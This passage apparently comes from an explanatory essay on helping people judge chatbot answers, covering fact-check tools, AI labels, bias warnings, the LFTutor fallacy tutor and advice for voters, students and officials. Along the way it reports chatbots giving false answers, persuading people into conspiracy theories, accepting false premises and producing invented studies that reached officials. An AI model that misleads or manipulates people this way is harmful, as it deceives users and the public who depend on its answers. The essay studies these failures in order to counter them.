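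The assistant always gave false information, so the experiment cannot show whether the buttons helped users tell true answers from false ones. A tool that cast doubt on every answer could have produced the same result. Real automated checkers also raise false alarms, and when the model is mostly accurate, these can outnumber the correct warnings.

How a tool presents its result may matter too. In AP-NORC's summer poll, only 9 percent of people said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual because an AI had verified it. But 71 percent said it was very or extremely important that factual information come with an explanation of how it was gathered. A link to the relevant passage in a source might therefore convince more people than a green tick.

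Searching the web does not reliably help. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false and misleading news in which searching online made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate an article as true. In their own study, people who consulted another AI system answered more accurately, but people who used ordinary web search did not. The participants chose their own sources, so those who asked a second AI may have been better at using chatbots. Checking with a second AI can also fail because both models can make the same mistake.

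Checking claims one at a time does not protect people from selective evidence. A tool that confirms the turnout figures from the East of Velmark may even make a user trust the misleading argument more.

### Labels and warnings of bias

According to the Pew Research Center (2025), Americans think it is important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text, but many doubt that they can. They could learn this from a label, but they would still need another way to judge whether the text is true.

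Models may also keep much of their persuasive effect when people know the source. Everyone in the election and conspiracy theory experiments received a notice about the AI beforehand, and the models still shifted their opinions. Without a comparison group that got no notice, the experiments can't rule out that the notices reduced persuasion somewhat.

Labels should be most useful against invented personal experience, such as the Reddit comment about in-laws from El Salvador. A label would have removed the reason to believe that story without giving anyone a reason to doubt a correct unemployment figure in the same thread.

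A warning that a chatbot is politically biased is riskier because readers learn which side the chatbot favors. In the straw man experiment, the side an argument supported affected its rating about four times as much as the fallacy did. If readers are told that a chatbot leans left, conservatives might reject its accurate claims and progressives might accept its errors. Researchers could test this by showing true and false claims to people from both parties, with and without the warning, and measuring whether it changes how well each group tells them apart.

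A more specific warning would probably do less damage. If a chatbot pointed out that a source was partisan, readers could discount only the claims that depend on it. Chatbots almost never did this in NewsGuard's audit.

### Teaching people to recognize fallacies

*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a chatbot tutor called LFTutor. A learner defends a fallacious passage from a US presidential debate, and the tutor tries to help the learner find the flaw. It breaks the learner's argument into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects them. It then asks for any missing part, or offers a counterargument if the argument is complete but flawed.

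In the paper's example, a learner thinks a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in scandals. The tutor asks for cases where the friend's behaviour harmed the candidate's work. The question draws the learner's attention to the unstated assumption that a friend's misconduct shows something about the candidate.

An ordinary chatbot is a poor substitute. In a pilot study, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o play both teacher and student. In 53 percent of the dialogues, the teacher never explicitly challenged the student. In 90 percent, it relied on a single strategy, recommending a broader context and balanced perspectives.

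Twenty people tried LFTutor and rated it above the ordinary models, but their ratings do not show that they became better at recognizing fallacies. To test that, researchers would have to give people new arguments some weeks later. The test would need to include sound arguments, because the training might only teach people to call everything a fallacy. Singh's pairs of sound and fallacious arguments would suit such a test.

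The emotional framing study gives some reason for caution about short lessons. Its participants had completed higher education and had just averaged 3.81 out of 5 on a practice quiz, but they still often chose the wrong label. A course on fallacies, however good, would also not help people recognize an invented study.

### Asking the model for the other side

A user can also ask the chatbot to argue against its own answer. This is the easiest remedy for selective evidence, because a good opponent would bring up what the first answer left out. On Velmark, the user might ask, "Were there other trials, and did any of them have the opposite result?" This is better than asking for balance in general because the user is requesting a specific kind of missing evidence.

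The closest evidence comes from the conspiracy theory experiments, where corrective conversations worked, but those participants had just learned that the AI had probably misled them. An ordinary user has to suspect a problem before asking about it.

Asking a model for the other side can also mislead users whose first answer was accurate. In experiments, GPT-4o argued people into conspiracy theories about as effectively as it argued them out, so asking for the other side after an accurate answer could do as much harm as asking after a false answer does good. Telling the model to use only accurate evidence should reduce that risk, as it did in those experiments. Hearing both sides is less risky on a contested position such as the voting age, because neither conclusion is simply false.

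How users word a question also affects the answer. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tests chatbots with simulated users who want either to verify a claim or to have it confirmed. It cites earlier evidence that AI systems are more likely to accept misinformation when a question assumes it. "Is this true?" is therefore safer than "Why is this true?" Asking a model whether an argument contains a fallacy is a bad test, because in Singh's study that question led models to reject many sound arguments.

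### Voters, students and officials

Voters told NPR that they use chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. Chatbots are most useful in these races, but their answers are also hardest to check. When Johnson asked about immigration in the West Virginia Senate race, ChatGPT listed several of Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions. It said there was less detailed material on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and that it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence. The answer was honest, but it left Johnson with a fuller picture of Capito than of Fetty Anderson. A voter in this position could check the one or two claims that would decide their vote and look up deadlines on an official site.

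Students often ask about subjects they are only beginning to learn, so they may not know enough to suspect an invented claim. A student who asks for an essay on one side of a question may never see the evidence on the other. Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that lessons on how these systems fail could help. But a student who always asks a model to find errors may get little practice at finding them, and so have trouble in an exam or a live debate.

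Officials who use a model's text can mislead people who have never used a chatbot. People who read the text in a council report don't see the conversation or any label that came with it, and they may assume that staff have checked the sources. The invented studies in Alaska and Tromsø reached the public in this way. Officials also have more time to check sources than someone in the middle of a conversation. Comparing 60 references with the sentences that cite them would take five hours at five minutes each, which is a short time to spend before closing a school. A colleague who opposes the proposal could then look for evidence that the draft leaves out.
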